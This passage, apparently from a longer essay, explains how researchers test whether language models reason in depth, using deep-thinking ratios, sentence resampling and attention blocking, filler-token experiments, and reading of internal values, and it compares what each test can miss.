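The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. With gpt-oss-120B at medium effort on the 2025 AIME, it was 0.869 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.698 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chen and colleagues think the Kullback–Leibler divergence is unstable when early layers spread their predictions over many tokens. This explanation is reasonable, but ideally the correlation for a robust indicator of deep thinking would not change sign with the distance measure.

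**Results across effort levels.** When Chen and colleagues raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B, its accuracy rose and its deep-thinking ratio fell. They suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens, so each needs less revision in the late layers. They warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or between settings of the same model.

The ratio measures what share of an answer's tokens are deep-thinking tokens, not how many there are. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote two answers to a geometry problem. The wrong answer had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 per cent, while the right answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 per cent. The wrong answer therefore contained about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as the right answer, which contained about 710.

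Chen and colleagues also used the ratio to choose between answers. They started 48 attempts at each problem, continued only the half with the highest ratios after 50 tokens, and took the most common answer. With gpt-oss-120B on the 2025 AIME, this scored 94.7 per cent, against 92.7 for a vote among all 48. That difference is less than one of the competition's 30 problems, but the method also used about half as many tokens.

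It is less clear that this method selects deep reasoning. After 50 tokens, a model has usually done little more than start to interpret the problem, so the ratio can't reflect any checking it does thousands of tokens later. The ratio may instead detect a promising start. The experiments didn't vary the ratio alone, so we don't know whether late changes in the layers cause better answers or only accompany them.

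### Removing and replacing steps

Changing a step is a more direct test of whether it matters. Wang and Reid did this crudely by replacing a correct step in a supplied reasoning trace with an incorrect one, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 percentage points. The models therefore use the content of the trace. But an incorrect step may lower accuracy even if the correct one was unnecessary.

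In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) developed finer tests, mainly on a DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

An older method is to stop the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. If its answers change after a sentence, that sentence seems important. By this test, sentences containing calculations matter most. But the test can miss the importance of an earlier sentence that made the calculation inevitable. Deciding to test day 8 would not help the snail solver answer immediately, but it would lead to the calculation that does.

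Bogdan and colleagues therefore cut a trace just before a sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. They counted only cases where the model replaced the sentence with one that meant something different. If 90 per cent of the continuations with the sentence reach the right answer and only 40 per cent of those without it do, the sentence matters a great deal. By this test, the most important sentences are usually those that make a plan or express doubt about earlier work.

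For example, one problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each of its five digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was at first heading for an answer of 20. But 6 is 110 in binary, and the leading zero that would pad the first group to four digits doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Its chance of ending with the right answer jumped at that point, before it had calculated anything. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence did not reveal how important this decision was.

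The study also tested direct links between sentences. A transformer uses earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on the model's predictions in later sentences. In the binary example, this linked the decision to recheck 20 with the later discovery that the two answers disagreed, and with the final explanation of the mistake. We would hope to find such links in a genuine check.

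The two methods, blocking attention and resampling, agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention tests direct effects while resampling also includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in its training. Twenty traces from one main model are too few to support general claims about reasoning with much confidence.

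Both methods can miss a step that has a substitute. If the snail solver would always have checked day 8 later, replacing the first check wouldn't change the answer, even though the solver needs one of the two checks. A low score for a sentence therefore doesn't prove that the sentence was filler.

### Thinking behind meaningless tokens

A model can benefit from producing a trace before it answers even when the trace is only dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by training a small transformer to say whether any three items in a list fitted a rule. Each item had several digits, and the three digits in every position had to add up to a multiple of 10, as 4, 7 and 9 do. With lists of 12 items, the network was right 66 per cent of the time when it answered at once, which was close to guessing, and 100 per cent of the time when it produced a row of dots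 first.

The dots give the network more places to compute. At each dot, it can add a different pair of items in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. It can do this at every dot at once, then collect the results when it answers. But a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written step can. Dots therefore let a network do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the chain of steps that depend on each other, so they wouldn't remove the limit on rearranging cups that makes written steps necessary on long enough lists.

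Pfau and colleagues also found this use of dots hard to learn. Networks learned it when half the training examples showed written steps that could be carried out in parallel. Networks trained on dots alone did no better than networks given no dots. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier results didn't help either. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler on ordinary tests, so the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to benefit.

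Some later models do benefit without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 without letting them write out their reasoning.

| Task and model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a number and adding to it, DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Recalling two numbers and adding them, DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
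| Solving a system of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solving a system of equations, Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Brauer and colleagues then converted the internal values at the dots into predictions, much as Chen and colleagues did. When a model had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. In wrong answers, the two numbers often appeared without the sum, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate results 82 to 94 per cent of the time when they used another language model to interpret the values.

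To check that the model used these values, the researchers copied them from the dots in one question to the dots in another. With the equations, this changed the answer in about 35 per cent of cases, and in 6.4 per cent the model gave the exact answer to the question the values came from. The values clearly affect the answer, but the model must also rely on information elsewhere, or it would give that exact answer more often.

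Filler doesn't always work this way. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, which depended on the model, the task and the kind of filler. On multiplication with no worked examples, filler helped Qwen3-235B even when the filler tokens couldn't use anything that came before them, so the model can't have been working on the question at those tokens. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may have changed where the model directed its attention. With Qwen3.5-397B, using words such as the names of animals or fruits as filler lowered accuracy on multiplication from 90.6 per cent to nearly zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers.

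Across a wider set of tests, *Think Fast* (2026) found no overall benefit from filler, although repeating the question once helped a little. Wang and Reid likewise found that irrelevant padding rarely helped on school arithmetic. Filler may help more often if developers train models to use it, since *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that blocks of filler can serve as a workspace after suitable training.

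### What each test can miss

No single test covers everything that people mean by deep reasoning.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same plan | Whether more words on one approach go with better answers | The benefit of finding a better approach |
| Deep-thinking ratio | Predictions that change late in the network | Whether the changes help, and how much thinking there is in total |
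| Replacing a step | Whether the step affects the final answer | Steps with substitutes, and computation that the words don't express |
| Adding filler | Whether extra tokens help when their content is irrelevant | What the model computes, and why the tokens help |
| Reading and copying internal values | Particular results that the model holds and uses | Results in a form that researchers can't interpret |

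Only tests that look inside the network can identify thinking that never appears in the text. The chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied writes no trace, yet they found that it uses information about a later move. A language model could likewise look several steps ahead and then write one short sentence. Counting tokens would make this look like shallow reasoning, and so would replacing steps, because there would be hardly any to replace.

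Combining tests can answer questions that no single test can. To find out whether the snail check was genuine, we could stop the model just before it and ask for an answer many times. If the model already answers "day 8" nearly every time, it had probably found the mistake earlier, and the check didn't change the answer. If it answers "day 10", we could replace the check with a different sentence and have the model continue many times. If most of those continuations end in "day 10", while most of those with the check end in "day 8", the check changed the answer. We could then look for the snail's height of 7 metres in the model's internal values and change it to 6. If the model was using the height, it should conclude that the snail needs another day.
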